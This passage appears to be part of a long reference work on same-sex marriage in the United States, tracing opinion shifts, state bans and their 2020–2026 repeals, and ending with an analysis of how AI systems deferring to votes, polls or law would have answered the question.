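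A rough calculation for 2004 to 2014, when support rose from 30% to 56%, gives a similar answer. About 17% of adults in 2014 had turned eighteen since 2004, and about 70% of people that age supported same-sex marriage. About 11% of the adults alive in 2004 had died. Even if all of them had been opponents, these changes in the population alone would have raised support only to about 40%. At least 16 of the 26 points must have come from people who changed their minds, and probably more, since some of those who died were supporters.

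In 2005 Klarman predicted that demographics would eventually produce a large majority for same-sex marriage. He was right about the direction, but generational change alone was too slow to produce a majority by 2014. A movement that only waited for the young to grow up would have waited much longer for one.

In a 2013 Pew survey, 28% of supporters of same-sex marriage said they had once held a different view. The most common reason they gave was knowing someone gay. Such answers are unreliable, partly because gay people are more likely to come out to friends who already seem sympathetic. The sociologist Daniel DellaPosta reduced that problem by using survey data from people interviewed several times between 2006 and 2010. Those who already had a gay acquaintance at the start moved further toward supporting same-sex marriage than similar people without one.

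Politicians' support had a more limited effect. After Obama endorsed same-sex marriage in May 2012, Public Policy Polling found that support for Maryland's law among Black voters had risen from 39% in March to 55%. In the November exit poll, it was just under half, so some of the gain may have faded. Obama seems to have persuaded some people who trusted him, but he was mostly following public opinion, since Gallup had found majority support nationwide a year before his endorsement.

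Rosenberg attributed the change to culture, including television comedies with gay characters such as *Will & Grace*, and argued from this that litigation had not mattered. Keck sensibly replied that a program could change minds by making gay people more familiar, but so could news coverage of a lesbian couple who had married after fifty years together. Weddings were also occasions on which people came out to cousins and coworkers. Nobody has measured how much of the change in opinion came from the weddings and the news coverage of them, and this is the main gap in the case that the rulings hastened acceptance.

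### The amendments that outlasted their majorities

D'Emilio feared that the bans would survive "as a residue" long after the panic that produced them. This part of the charge holds up best. The rulings did much to cause the constitutional bans, since most of the states that adopted them already banned same-sex marriage by statute, and only their courts seemed likely to overturn those statutes. If Massachusetts legislators had legalized same-sex marriage on their own, voters elsewhere might have disliked it just as much, but they would have had less reason to fear their own judges.

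In 2009 Keck thought this damage was modest. No state had recognized same-sex marriage before the lawsuits, and he cited the political scientist Daniel Pinello's judgment that amendments had blocked a realistic chance of early recognition only in California and Wisconsin. But opinion moved faster than either expected. In 2013 legislators in Delaware, Minnesota, Rhode Island and Illinois, which had no constitutional ban, legalized same-sex marriage by statute. Colorado's constitution had banned it since 2006, so legislators there could pass only civil unions. Nevada's legislators began repealing their state's ban, but the repeal could not reach voters until 2016, and campaigners in Oregon had to start collecting signatures to put a repeal on the ballot.

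Other couples lost benefits they already had. Keck found that amendments endangered partner benefits in at least eight states, including Michigan, where public employees had to fight in court to keep their families' health insurance. The couples who gained most from *Goodridge* lived in Massachusetts, while many of those harmed by the amendments that followed lived in states that were far from allowing same-sex marriage. Movement lawyers could reasonably decide that the overall gain justified this harm, but the Michigan families had no say in that decision.

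Klarman softened his view in a 2013 book, concluding that litigation had probably helped the cause more than it had hurt it. By the time of *Obergefell*, he thought the Supreme Court could rule for the couples without much risk.

How long the amendments lasted depended on the federal courts. Oregon's ban ended in May 2014 and those in Colorado and Nevada that October, so same-sex couples there waited about a year longer to marry than couples in Minnesota and Delaware. Keck had predicted that same-sex marriage would probably reach states such as Alabama and Mississippi through a federal order, which their amendments could not stop. But the Supreme Court decided *Obergefell* by one vote, so the remaining amendments could easily have lasted much longer.

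## Opinion, repeal votes and legal challenges since 2015

*Obergefell* stopped states from enforcing their bans on same-sex marriage, but the bans stayed in their constitutions. Only the states can remove them, and most of the thirty that adopted one never have. If the Supreme Court overruled *Obergefell*, officials could enforce the bans again without a new vote. In 2026, the Virginia Department of Elections told voters in *Proposed Constitutional Amendment, Question 2* that this was true of their state's ban. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, had signed a statute in 2024 requiring clerks to license couples regardless of sex, but the state constitution would have overridden it if *Obergefell* were overruled.

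### Thomas's concurrence in *Dobbs*

In June 2022 the Supreme Court overruled its abortion precedents in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. Justice Alito, writing for the majority, applied the *Glucksberg* test of whether a right is deeply rooted in the nation's history. Kennedy had declined to apply this test in *Obergefell*, and a right to same-sex marriage would almost certainly fail it, as the three dissenting justices pointed out. Alito answered that abortion was different because it destroys a potential life, and that the opinion cast no doubt on precedents about other subjects.

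Thomas agreed with the result, but in a concurrence that no other justice joined, he urged the Court to reconsider *Obergefell* and its rulings on contraception and sodomy. He thinks the due process clause guarantees fair procedure and no unwritten rights. But Kennedy's opinion in *Obergefell* also relied on equal protection, so a majority that shared Thomas's view of due process would still have had to address that argument before overruling the decision.

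Judges are also slower to overrule a precedent when people have arranged their lives around it. By 2025 more than 800,000 same-sex couples were married, according to a Williams Institute figure cited in *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026). Those couples own homes, raise children and draw benefits as spouses. Alito found no such concrete reliance on precedent in the abortion cases.

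### What the Respect for Marriage Act guarantees

Thomas's concurrence alarmed Congress enough that it passed the Respect for Marriage Act within six months. The vote was 61 to 36 in the Senate and 258 to 169 in the House, with 12 Republican senators and 39 Republican representatives in favor. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, whose members had done much to pass Proposition 8, supported the act. President Biden signed it in December 2022.

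The Respect for Marriage Act repealed the Defense of Marriage Act. The federal government must recognize a marriage between two people if it was valid where and when they married. State officials may not refuse to honor a marriage from another state because of the spouses' sex, race, ethnicity or national origin. Nonprofit religious groups do not have to host or perform weddings.

The Act does not require any state to issue licences to same-sex couples. Without *Obergefell*, a clerk in Dallas could turn a same-sex couple away, but Texas would have to recognize their marriage if they married in New Mexico. The Act would not require Texas to recognize the marriage of a couple who had married in Dallas in 2018, because its recognition requirement for states covers only marriages from other states. Such couples would have to rely on Texas judges, who might well uphold their marriages, as California's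 did for the 18,000 couples who had married before Proposition 8.

Congress could repeal the Act by an ordinary majority vote. Opponents could also challenge it in court, since the Supreme Court has said little about how far the full faith and credit clause lets Congress require one state to recognize another's marriages.

### Kim Davis and the state resolutions

Kim Davis, the clerk of Rowan County, Kentucky, stopped issuing marriage licences after *Obergefell* and spent five nights in jail for defying a court order. A jury later awarded $100,000 to a couple she had refused. In 2025 she asked the Supreme Court to rule that her religious freedom shielded her from paying, and to overrule *Obergefell*. The justices declined without comment to hear the case that November.

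Axios' *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* overstates the refusal's significance by calling it a signal that *Obergefell* is settled law. Four votes are enough to take a case, so at least six justices declined this one, and none of the three remaining *Obergefell* dissenters published an objection. But the dispute was mainly about one official's defence against damages, so a justice who wanted to overrule *Obergefell* had good reason to wait for a case that raised the question more directly.

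Idaho's House passed a resolution asking the Supreme Court to undo *Obergefell*, but such a resolution has no legal force, and judges can act only on a lawsuit. Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux report bills calling for a ban in at least eleven states, most of which did not advance, and bills to protect same-sex marriage in about as many. Tennessee's House passed a measure letting private citizens and organizations refuse to recognize same-sex marriages. Such a law could matter more than Idaho's resolution because couples could sue over it.

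### Five repeal votes

Supporters of same-sex marriage have meanwhile gone back to the voters, and so far they have won every time.

| State | Repeal vote | Yes | Vote that adopted the clause | What the repeal did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | November 2020 | 62% | 67% (2002) | Replaced the ban with a duty to recognize marriages regardless of gender |
| California | November 2024 | 63% | 52% (2008) | Replaced Proposition 8 with a fundamental right to marry |
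| Colorado | November 2024 | 64% | 55% (2006) | Deleted the ban |
| Hawaii | November 2024 | 56% | 71% (1998) | Deleted the legislature's power to limit marriage |
| Virginia | November 2026 | 58% (unofficial) | 57% (2006) | Replaced the ban with a right to marry |

Hawaii counts blank ballots as no votes, and its repeal measure passed with only about 51% of all ballots. Same-sex couples could already marry there under the 2013 statute, but the repealed clause would have let a later legislature end that right. Any law that did so now would face the equal protection argument that succeeded in *Baehr*.

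Democratic-majority legislatures referred all five measures to voters, in states that Biden won in 2020. In 2004 the bans' sponsors had likewise chosen favorable states. The repeal votes are good evidence that opinion moved in those five states, but weak evidence about opinion in Tennessee or Texas.

### Virginia changes its mind

Repealing Virginia's ban took years because two successive legislatures, with a House election in between, must approve identical wording before it goes to voters. Legislators passed a repeal in 2021, but Republicans won the House that autumn and stopped it in committee. When Democrats tried again in January 2025, the House approved the repeal 58 to 35, with seven Republicans in favor, according to Cardinal News' *Virginia's ban on same-sex marriage may have been rendered moot* (2025). One of the seven, Tom Garrett, represented a county that had voted 60% for the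 ban. He took the libertarian view that government perhaps shouldn't be involved in marriage at all.

More than 400 pastors signed an open letter against the amendment. The letter's author, Ben Purves of Occoquan Bible Church, believes that God defined marriage and that voters have no right to reshape it. The Family Foundation, a conservative group, objected to the word "gender" in the amendment and predicted harm to girls' sports and religious liberty. John Reid, a gay Republican who had run for lieutenant governor, said the amendment "doesn't provide protection for people who sincerely don't agree with gay marriage" (quoted in Ballotpedia's *Virginia Remove Constitutional Same Sex Marriage Ban Amendment (2026)*).

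Supporters answered that state law already lets religious organizations refuse to perform any marriage. The First Amendment also protects clergy, so the fear that ministers would have to officiate was unfounded. Reid's objection was stronger for people who weren't clergy. Nevada's 2020 amendment wrote the clergy's right to refuse into the constitution, while Virginia's left it in a statute that a later legislature could change.

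Middleburg Eccentric's *How Middleburg Voted* (2026) gave the count as 57.4% to 42.6% in favor on the morning after the November 3 vote. Later unofficial returns put support at 57.9%. Metro Weekly reported that 87% voted in favor in Charlottesville, while 85% voted against in rural Buchanan County.

Woods (2026), in *Voter turnout for Virginia constitutional amendments transcended partisanship*, writes that the marriage amendment and two others on the ballot won across party lines. Her evidence is that the abortion amendment got about 12,000 more votes than the Democratic senator, Mark Warner. In the morning-after count, the marriage amendment's vote share was almost four points lower than Warner's, so a fair number of his voters must have opposed it or skipped it.

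Guerra, in *Virginia's three amendments drew mixed results in 21 cities, counties*, lists Danville, Emporia and three counties that supported the amendments on abortion and on voting rights for people leaving prison but rejected the one on marriage. York and Goochland counties, which usually vote Republican, supported the marriage amendment and rejected the one on voting rights. So some Republicans there probably voted for same-sex marriage, though county totals can't identify them.

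### The suit to void the result

Purves had sued before the election. State law required clerks to post a proposed amendment at courthouses at least three months before the House election that falls between the two legislative votes, and he alleges that they did not do so in 2025. He wants a court to void the amendment on that ground, regardless of the vote. Metro Weekly's *Virginia Pastor Sues to Block Repeal of Same-Sex Marriage Ban* (2026) reports that the amendment's supporters called the suit a last-ditch attempt to save an unenforceable ban.

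The complaint is serious because Virginia's supreme court had already struck down a redistricting amendment that voters approved in the spring of 2026. Legislators repealed the posting rule from July 1, and the state's lawyers argue that a legislature with the power to set the procedure can also change it. A Campbell County judge dismissed a similar suit against the abortion amendment that month, and the plaintiff planned to appeal. In Virginia Mercury's *Legal challenge seeking to block Virginia’s reproductive rights constitutional amendment dismissed* (2026), legal experts were unsure whether a ruling in her favor would also invalidate the marriage amendment.

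A second suit against the abortion amendment came before Judge Jack Hurley in Tazewell County, who had also ruled in the redistricting case. Rich Kelsey, a legal expert interviewed for WVTF's *A legal challenge seeks to block the new constitutional amendment* (2026), thought the procedural claim was more likely to succeed than the claim that the ballot wording was misleading. Woods reports in *Judge to decide Dec. 4 if Virginia’s reproductive rights constitutional amendment* that, after a hearing in late November, Hurley planned to rule on December 4, three days before the state elections board was due to certify the results. Purves's suit was still pending in November. Unless a court intervenes, the amendment takes effect on January 1, 2027.

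Opponents of same-sex marriage spent two decades asking judges to respect popular votes, so this suit looks inconsistent. They can reply that the people's constitution sets the rules for amending it. Supporters of same-sex marriage made a similar argument against Proposition 8 in *Strauss v. Horton*.

### Where couples could marry without *Obergefell*

The table below sorts the states by their own laws as of 2025, together with Virginia's 2026 vote.

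| Without *Obergefell* | States | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional ban, and citizens can propose a repeal by initiative | Arizona, Arkansas, Florida, Michigan, Missouri, Montana, Nebraska, North Dakota, Ohio, Oklahoma, Oregon, South Dakota | 12 |
| Constitutional ban, and a repeal normally has to start in the legislature | Alabama, Alaska, Georgia, Idaho, Kansas, Kentucky, Louisiana, Mississippi, North Carolina, South Carolina, Tennessee, Texas, Utah, Wisconsin | 14 |
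| Ban by statute only | Indiana, Pennsylvania, West Virginia, Wyoming | 4 |
| Same-sex couples could still marry | California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Hawaii, Illinois, Iowa, Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts, Minnesota, Nevada, New Hampshire, New Jersey, New Mexico, New York, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia, Washington | 20 |

The bans would return at different times. In many states a federal court order still forbids officials to enforce the ban, and someone would have to ask a judge to lift it. An attorney general who favored same-sex marriage might delay asking. Iowa's place in the last row depends on *Varnum*, which the state's supreme court could overrule, and Virginia's depends on the lawsuit.

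Virginians for Marriage Equality warned that if *Obergefell* were overturned while the state's old ban was still in place, thousands of people would lose hospital visitation rights, inheritance protections and the right to make medical decisions for a spouse. The warning overstates the danger for couples already married, because the Respect for Marriage Act would cover those who had married in other states, and courts might well protect the rest. Couples who had not yet married would lose the most, because they would have to travel for a wedding. In states whose bans also cover civil unions, they could not get even a civil union at home.

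### Gallup's peak and the Republican decline

Gallup has asked its marriage question every May since *Obergefell*, along with one on whether gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable.

| May | Same-sex marriage should be valid | Gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 60% | 63% |
| 2019 | 63% | 63% |
| 2021 | 70% | 69% |
| 2022 | 71% | 71% |
| 2023 | 71% | 64% |
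| 2024 | 69% | 64% |
| 2025 | 68% | 64% |
| 2026 | 65% | 62% |

The 2026 poll reached 1,001 adults and has a margin of error of four points, so the margin on the difference between two such polls is about 5.7 points (the square root of 4² + 4²). The three-point fall since 2025 could therefore easily be chance, while the six-point fall since 2023 is only just outside the margin. Measuring from the highest reading also exaggerates a decline. Average support fell from about 71% in 2021 to 2023 to about 67% in 2024 to 2026, which is again at the edge of what chance could produce. National support has stopped rising and has probably slipped a little.

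The decline among Republicans is much clearer. Their support fell from 55% in 2021 and 2022 to 37% in 2026, the same level as in 2015. A poll of this size includes roughly 300 Republicans, so the margin of error for that group is about seven points. An 18-point drop is far more than sampling error can explain. If Republicans are between a quarter and a third of adults, the drop in their support alone would lower the national figure by 4.5 to 6 points, which is most of the overall fall. In 2026, 87% of Democrats and 67% of independents supported same-sex marriage.

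These figures do not show how many individuals changed their minds. Some people who supported same-sex marriage may have stopped calling themselves Republicans, and some opponents may have started to. Only repeated interviews with the same people could separate changes of opinion from changes of party.

Jeffrey Jones, a senior editor at Gallup, told Axios that the 2024 presidential campaign might have contributed to the decline. The campaign cannot fully explain it, because the share of adults who found gay relations morally acceptable fell seven points between May 2022 and May 2023. Political conflict over transgender people may also have contributed. The share who called changing one's gender morally acceptable fell from 46% in 2021 to 38% in 2026, and only 5% of Republicans agreed. The two declines overlap, but no one has shown that one caused the other.

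The later decline in Republican support for same-sex marriage does not look like a backlash against *Obergefell*, because that support rose for several years after the ruling. The decline also runs against the generational trend, since 78% of adults under 35 support same-sex marriage, compared with 52% of those 55 and over.

### Have voters ratified the ruling?

Voters in Nevada, California, Colorado, Hawaii and Virginia once voted against same-sex marriage and later voted to undo that decision. The later votes were on state constitutions, so a voter could support the change and still agree with Chief Justice Roberts that judges should have left the matter alone.

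In the fourteen states where repeal of a same-sex marriage ban has to start in the legislature, its chances depend heavily on party. When the Respect for Marriage Act passed in 2022, most Republicans told Gallup they supported same-sex marriage, and Republican votes in the Senate got the act past a filibuster. The lawyer Shannon Minter told Axios that such cooperation is "almost unthinkable now". Six in ten Republicans nationally now say same-sex marriages should not be valid, and Republicans hold most of the legislative seats across the fourteen states. A Republican legislator who proposed a repeal there would risk a primary challenge, even if most of the state's voters would approve it.

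## How an AI that deferred to popular votes would have treated the issue

A *deference rule* determines whose verdict an AI system adopts on a contested moral or political question. A company that runs a chatbot has some reason to want one, because millions of people ask chatbots such questions and few would accept the opinions of the company's staff as the answer. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, lists the main candidates: average opinion, expert judgment, democratic consensus, fundamental rights, or the interests of the most vulnerable. He points out that popularity does not make a discriminatory policy just, but adds that people may accuse a model that resists a common prejudice of failing to represent human values.

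A popular vote seems like the most democratic authority an AI could defer to. Same-sex marriage is a good test of that idea because voters, pollsters, legislators and judges all addressed the same question, sometimes within weeks of each other.

### Five deference rules

- The *last-vote rule*: adopt the result of the latest binding popular vote where the user lives, and keep it until another vote replaces it, even if a court stops officials from enforcing it.
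- The *poll rule*: adopt whatever more than half of adults there currently tell pollsters.
- The *law-in-force rule*: adopt the law that officials must follow today, court rulings included.
- The *assembly rule*: adopt the verdict of a body of citizens, chosen at least partly by lot, that has heard both sides.
- The *rights-limited rule*: adopt the last vote unless it denies something on a fixed list of rights, in which case the list decides.

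The table shows whether same-sex couples should be able to marry under each rule. The rules and answers are this reference's own reasoning from the votes, polls and rulings. Nobody has built such a system, and some entries are open to argument. In the last column, the first answer assumes a broad list of rights that includes marrying a person of either sex, and the second assumes a narrow list that does not.

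| Place and date | Last vote | Poll majority | Law in force | Assembly | Vote limited by rights (broad / narrow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, December 1998 | No answer | No | No | No answer | Yes / no answer |
| Massachusetts, June 2004 | No answer | No | Yes | No answer | No answer |
| California, October 2008 | No | Unclear | Yes | No answer | Yes / no |
| California, December 2008 | No | No answer | No | No answer | Yes / no |
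| Ireland, June 2015 | Yes | Yes | No, until November | Yes | Yes / yes |
| Alabama, July 2015 | No | No | Yes | No answer | Yes / no |
| Ohio, December 2026 | No | Probably yes | Yes | No answer | Yes / no |
| Virginia, December 2026 | Yes, not yet certified | Yes | Yes | No answer | Yes / yes |

The rules give the same answer only in Ireland and Virginia, where people had just voted yes, and even in Ireland the law did not change until November. Elsewhere the answer would have depended on which rule the designer chose.

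### Where the rules give no answer

An assistant using the last-vote rule would have had no vote to follow in Massachusetts, because legislators never let the question reach the ballot. In Hawaii, voters gave legislators the power to limit marriage, so an assistant that took the text literally would have had to report that voters had left the decision to the legislature. The assembly rule would have failed even more often, since only Ireland had convened an assembly.

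Pollsters asked about same-sex marriage almost everywhere, but they did not always find a majority. In October 2008, 52% of California's likely voters opposed Proposition 8, which would ban same-sex marriage, but 44% supported same-sex marriage itself. An assistant that deferred to majority opinion could have cited this survey for either side. After the election, opinion was split 47% to 48%, so neither side had a majority.

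When a poll offers three options, the result can depend on how preferences are counted. In the Iowa poll that Justice Cady cited, 28% wanted same-sex marriage, 30% civil unions and 32% neither. Choosing the most popular option would have meant no recognition. But if the marriage and no-recognition groups both ranked civil unions second, civil unions would have beaten same-sex marriage by 62% to 28% and no recognition by 58% to 32%. Neuman cites Kenneth Arrow's 1951 proof that no method of combining individual rankings can satisfy several reasonable democratic conditions at once. A designer who made the AI defer to polls to avoid taking a side would still have had to choose a counting method, which could have determined the answer in Iowa.

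The designer would also have to decide whose majority counts. Virginia approved its 2026 amendment with about 58% of the vote, but Guerra reported that about 52% of Danville voters rejected it. According to WVTF's *Most Black Virginians said yes to abortion, fewer to same-sex marriage* (2026), an early analysis found support as low as 30% in some Black communities. State lines are no less arbitrary. The line between Virginia and Tennessee runs down the main street of Bristol, and 81% of Tennessee voters backed a ban when the state last voted on same-sex marriage. An assistant using the last-vote rule would now support same-sex marriage on the Virginia side of the street and oppose it on the Tennessee side.

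The rights-limited rule also gives no answer where nobody has voted, and where there has been a vote, its answer depends on which rights are listed. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) says that men and women may marry without limitation due to race, nationality or religion. It does not say whether spouses may be of the same sex. An assistant using that list could have condemned Virginia's old ban on interracial marriage but would have had no clear ground for condemning its ban on same-sex marriage. Kennedy and Roberts disagreed in *Obergefell* about whether the right to marry covers same-sex couples, and the people drafting the list would face the same disagreement.

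Neuman also suggests testing whether a principle still looks defensible after swapping the identities of the people affected. Levinson did something like this in Hawaii when he imagined Genora Dancel as a man. The test works when both sides agree on what may be swapped, but opponents of same-sex marriage denied that the real and imagined couples were alike, because only the imagined one could conceive a child together.

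### Twenty years of Virginia

Virginians first voted on same-sex marriage in November 2006. The ban they approved took effect on January 1, 2007, according to WSLS's *Virginia voters to decide fate of same-sex marriage ban in state constitution* (2026). It also covered civil unions, so an assistant bound by that vote would have opposed those too, although voters could not vote on the two questions separately.

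According to The Advocate's *Virginia is asking voters to finish the work of marriage equality*, federal courts struck down Virginia's ban in 2014, in *Bostic v. Schaefer*, and couples began to marry that autumn after the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the state's appeal.

| Period | Last-vote rule | Law-in-force rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 2006 | No answer | No |
| November 2006 to October 2014 | No | No |
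| October 2014 to November 2026 | No | Yes |
| Since November 2026 | Yes | Yes |

For twelve years the assistant would have told Virginians that their married same-sex neighbors should not have been able to marry. Its answer would not have changed when national support for same-sex marriage passed 70%, or when a Republican governor signed a law in 2024 protecting these couples' access to marriage licenses, because neither was a popular vote.

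The delay is also weak evidence of what Virginians wanted. If opinion there followed the national polls, a majority supported same-sex marriage from the early 2010s, and a rule meant to defer to the majority would have contradicted it for more than a decade. Legislators controlled when repeal could go to voters. After Republicans won the House of Delegates in 2021, a committee stopped the repeal, and that committee would in effect have set the assistant's moral position for several more years. In Metro Weekly's *Virginia Voters Repeal Ban on Same-Sex Marriage* (2026), Delegate Kirk McPike says the constitution "should reflect the Commonwealth we are today", but an assistant following the last-vote rule would reflect voters' views from the last time the question was on the ballot.

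An AI that deferred to popular votes would still oppose same-sex marriage in Ohio, where the most recent vote on it was the 2004 ban. A group that wants to repeal the ban needed about 413,000 valid signatures by July 2026 to get a vote that November, but it put the attempt off until 2027. According to WVXU's *Ohio group backing equal rights, same sex marriage amendments won't try for* (2026), its co-chair Lis Regula called this a strategy decision, partly because advertising costs less in a year with fewer candidates. The delay is sensible campaigning, but it would be strange for an AI to oppose same-sex marriage for another year partly because of advertising prices.

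Virginia's new result is not yet final either. Woods reports that the state elections board is due to certify the marriage amendment, with two others, on December 7, and that a pastor's lawsuit seeks to void it. Courts can void such votes. Virginians approved a redistricting amendment on April 21, 2026, but on May 8 the state's supreme court declared the referendum "null and void" by four votes to three, according to CityNews' *Virginia Supreme Court strikes down Democrats' redrawn US House maps* (2026). An assistant using the last-vote rule would have held the voters' position for seventeen days and then learned that the vote was invalid. A designer who chose the rule to keep judges out of moral questions would still need them to decide which votes are valid.

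### Reporting, judging, arguing and administering

The harm from a bad deference rule depends on what the AI is being used for. If a couple in Richmond had asked a chatbot in 2018 whether they could marry there, it would have needed to answer from the law in force, because any other rule would have produced a false answer. Cases are harder when officials disagree about the law, as federal and state judges did in Alabama in the spring of 2015. A good assistant there would have described both courts' orders and warned couples that a licence might be hard to get.

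The same couple might instead have asked whether they ought to be able to marry. A vote is some evidence on that question, since many people thought about it, and someone in a small minority has reason to be humble. But a vote does not contain reasons. An assistant that followed California law would have changed its answer from yes to no between October and December 2008, although nobody had produced a new argument about marriage in those weeks. An assistant that adopts the result as its own moral view has to defend it with arguments that played no part in its choice.

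Deference to the winners would do the most damage when people used the AI to make their own case, as many would. In 2025 a volunteer in Fairfax County might have wanted help with a speech for repeal, and Pastor Ben Purves might want help with his next open letter now that his side has lost. An assistant that helped only the side that won the last vote would make it harder for the other side to win the next one, yet it would change its position only after that side won. This would be a new way of blocking political change, and Ely wanted judges to prevent such blocking.

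The last job is administration, such as processing licence applications or checking who qualifies for a spouse's pension. When Kim Davis stopped issuing licences, couples in Rowan County could drive to another clerk. Software that deferred to Kentucky's 2004 vote could have refused couples in every county at once. An administrative system should follow the law in force, including court orders that most residents dislike, because officials and judges can then find and correct its mistakes.

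An AI that followed the law would still have had to make some judgments. In Michigan, the dispute over whether the state's marriage amendment allowed public employers to insure their employees' same-sex partners lasted until 2008. An AI handling those claims before then would have had to choose an interpretation, and families' health insurance depended on that choice. A better design would have sent such claims to a person who could be held responsible for the decision.

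### What developers tell their models

AI developers have mostly told their models to be balanced rather than to defer to majority opinion. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models compares Claude's position to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant, who serves people across political divides. Under this constitution, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. Claude may decline to share a view when asked, and it should be able to make the strongest case for a position it does not hold, in terms its supporters would recognize. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, models were to take an objective point of view by default and describe significant views fairly.

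Under these policies a model would have served both the Fairfax volunteer and the pastor, which none of the five rules guarantees. It also would not have changed its moral position with each election.

Public opinion still has an influence, though, through the decision about which questions count as contested. Anthropic's document applies its reticence mainly to questions on which reasonable, informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous. Few people would want an AI to give a balanced view of slavery, for example. In 1971, when Minnesota's supreme court unanimously rejected Jack Baker and Michael McConnell's suit, almost nobody in public life thought that two men could marry, and a model built then might have treated their claim as a curiosity rather than as one side of a serious debate. Today about four in ten Virginia voters still oppose same-sex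 marriage, so the question looks contested, but if opposition fell low enough, a developer would presumably stop asking for balance. Somebody has to choose that threshold or decide that the level of opposition is the wrong measure.

Neuman sees another danger in the calm tone that training tends to produce. A model that acknowledges every perspective and then recommends a compromise can hide that people hold incompatible views. In this debate the compromise was civil unions. The Massachusetts court said they marked couples as second-class, and many people who voted for bans in 2004 also rejected civil unions. A model that habitually recommended the middle position would have been taking a side, and both camps had reasons to reject it.

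### When people change their minds

Most methods of training AI on human values collect people's judgments once and treat them as fixed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested how stable such judgments are. They asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. They made 60 choices in each of up to five sessions, over as much as two weeks. Six of the comparisons came back twice in every session, with the patients and facts in a different order.

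For each repeated comparison, the researchers calculated a stability score:

stability = times the person chose their more common answer ÷ times they saw the comparison

Someone who saw a comparison ten times and chose the same patient eight times would score 0.8. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, most often when the facts supported different choices. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each person's choices. With one common model design, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent reasoning both shifted than for people who were stable on both. For the shifting group, the models usually became less accurate as time passed after training.

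The results cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who completed at least three sessions. Those who stayed were probably more careful than those who dropped out, so the general public may be less consistent. The choices were hypothetical, and two weeks is very short compared with the history of marriage law.

Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI should follow a person's earlier or later preference when their moral views change. They argue that the AI should follow the later preference if the person has reflected or learned something, because that change is legitimate, but ignore the difference if the person was tired or distracted. They conclude that records of choices alone cannot reliably distinguish these cases, and that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well.

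Marriage polls shifted both because of how questions were asked and because people changed their minds. In May 2004, the order of Gallup's questions moved support for same-sex marriage by seven points, and an AI should not track that kind of change. In the General Social Survey, support rose from 30% to 56% between 2004 and 2014, and at least 16 of those 26 points came from people who changed their minds. A system that had learned every adult's answer in 2004 would have been wrong about roughly one in six of them by 2014, if not more.

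The legitimacy of that change is harder to judge than the kidney study might suggest. Supporters of same-sex marriage think people learned something true when a friend came out or a neighbor married. Girgis, George and Anderson could reply that people had absorbed a mistaken idea of marriage from a culture that no longer taught the right one. The distinction between learning and drift is useful for changes caused by fatigue or question order, but when values change, people on each side will apply it in their own favor.

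An earlier project tried to teach AI the direction of moral change. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022 and trained language models on it to stand in for the people of each of nine centuries. They measured each model's values along 19 dimensions and set three tasks. In the first, an AI had to keep up with values as they changed, and in the second, it had to match the values of people not yet born. In the third, the AI and the stand-in humans learned from each other.

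The method's weakness is that an AI scores well on prediction by resembling later generations, which assumes that they are morally better. Nearly all the text was also in English, and the researchers built their medieval "people" by further training modern models, which had already absorbed modern values. An AI that extrapolated from polls of Republicans before 2022 would have predicted more support for same-sex marriage, but Republican support fell from 55% to 37% over the next four years.

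Qiu and colleagues argue that an AI that only keeps up with changing values still tends to reinforce the status quo, because people listen to it.

### How a deferential AI could hold opinion in place

A simple calculation shows how this might happen. Suppose support for same-sex marriage would rise by *g* points a year without any AI. Suppose also that each year people close a fraction *k* of the gap between their own average opinion and the opinion that the AI expresses:

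next year's support = this year's support + g − k × (this year's support − the support the AI expresses)

In the General Social Survey figures for 2004 to 2014, support for same-sex marriage starts at 30% and rises by 2.6 points a year. At that rate, without an AI, support would pass 50% in about eight years. An assistant that adopted the majority view would oppose same-sex marriage in every conversation as long as most people opposed it.

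| Yearly pull toward the AI (*k*) | Years until a majority supports same-sex marriage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 0.02 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 47 |
| 0.06 | Never; support levels off at about 43% |

In the last row, the assistant never changes its answer because the majority required for a change never forms. Its designers would see that it agreed with most people every year and might conclude that the rule was working.

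An assistant that reported opinion accurately would do much less damage, because most of the damage comes from presenting a divided public as having a single view. If it told users every year that 30% supported same-sex marriage, with a pull of 0.05, support would take nine or ten years to reach a majority. If its makers updated the figure annually, the delay would be a few months.

The equation is only an illustration, and nobody has measured *k* for marriage. Qiu and colleagues cite research showing that opinionated language models can change users' beliefs. The history of same-sex marriage suggests caution about expecting large effects. The Proposition 8 advertisements did not shift opinion on same-sex marriage itself, and in Tankard and Paluck's survey, *Obergefell* changed what people thought others believed but not their own attitudes. But voters see an advertisement for a few weeks,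 while they may talk to an assistant every day for years. People might also react against the assistant, as some did against judges, which could move opinion in the opposite direction.

### The hindsight objection

A designer who learned from same-sex marriage to distrust majorities could go badly wrong on other issues, because on marriage the majority later changed its mind. Eight months after California's supreme court abolished the death penalty in 1972, voters restored it, and they refused to abolish it in 2012 and again in 2016. An assistant that had learned to side with courts against voters would have opposed most Californians for half a century on a question that thoughtful people still dispute. Judges have also taken positions that later opinion rejected, as in *Lochner*.

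A later majority's agreement with *Goodridge* does not prove that the decision was right, because majorities can be wrong. Someone who believes that marriage requires a man and a woman could read the Virginia table as evidence for the last-vote rule, since the rule would have rejected same-sex marriage for twelve years longer than the courts did. A critic who calls that delay a moral failure needs a reason that does not depend on polls, such as the harm to people whose partners died in the meantime.

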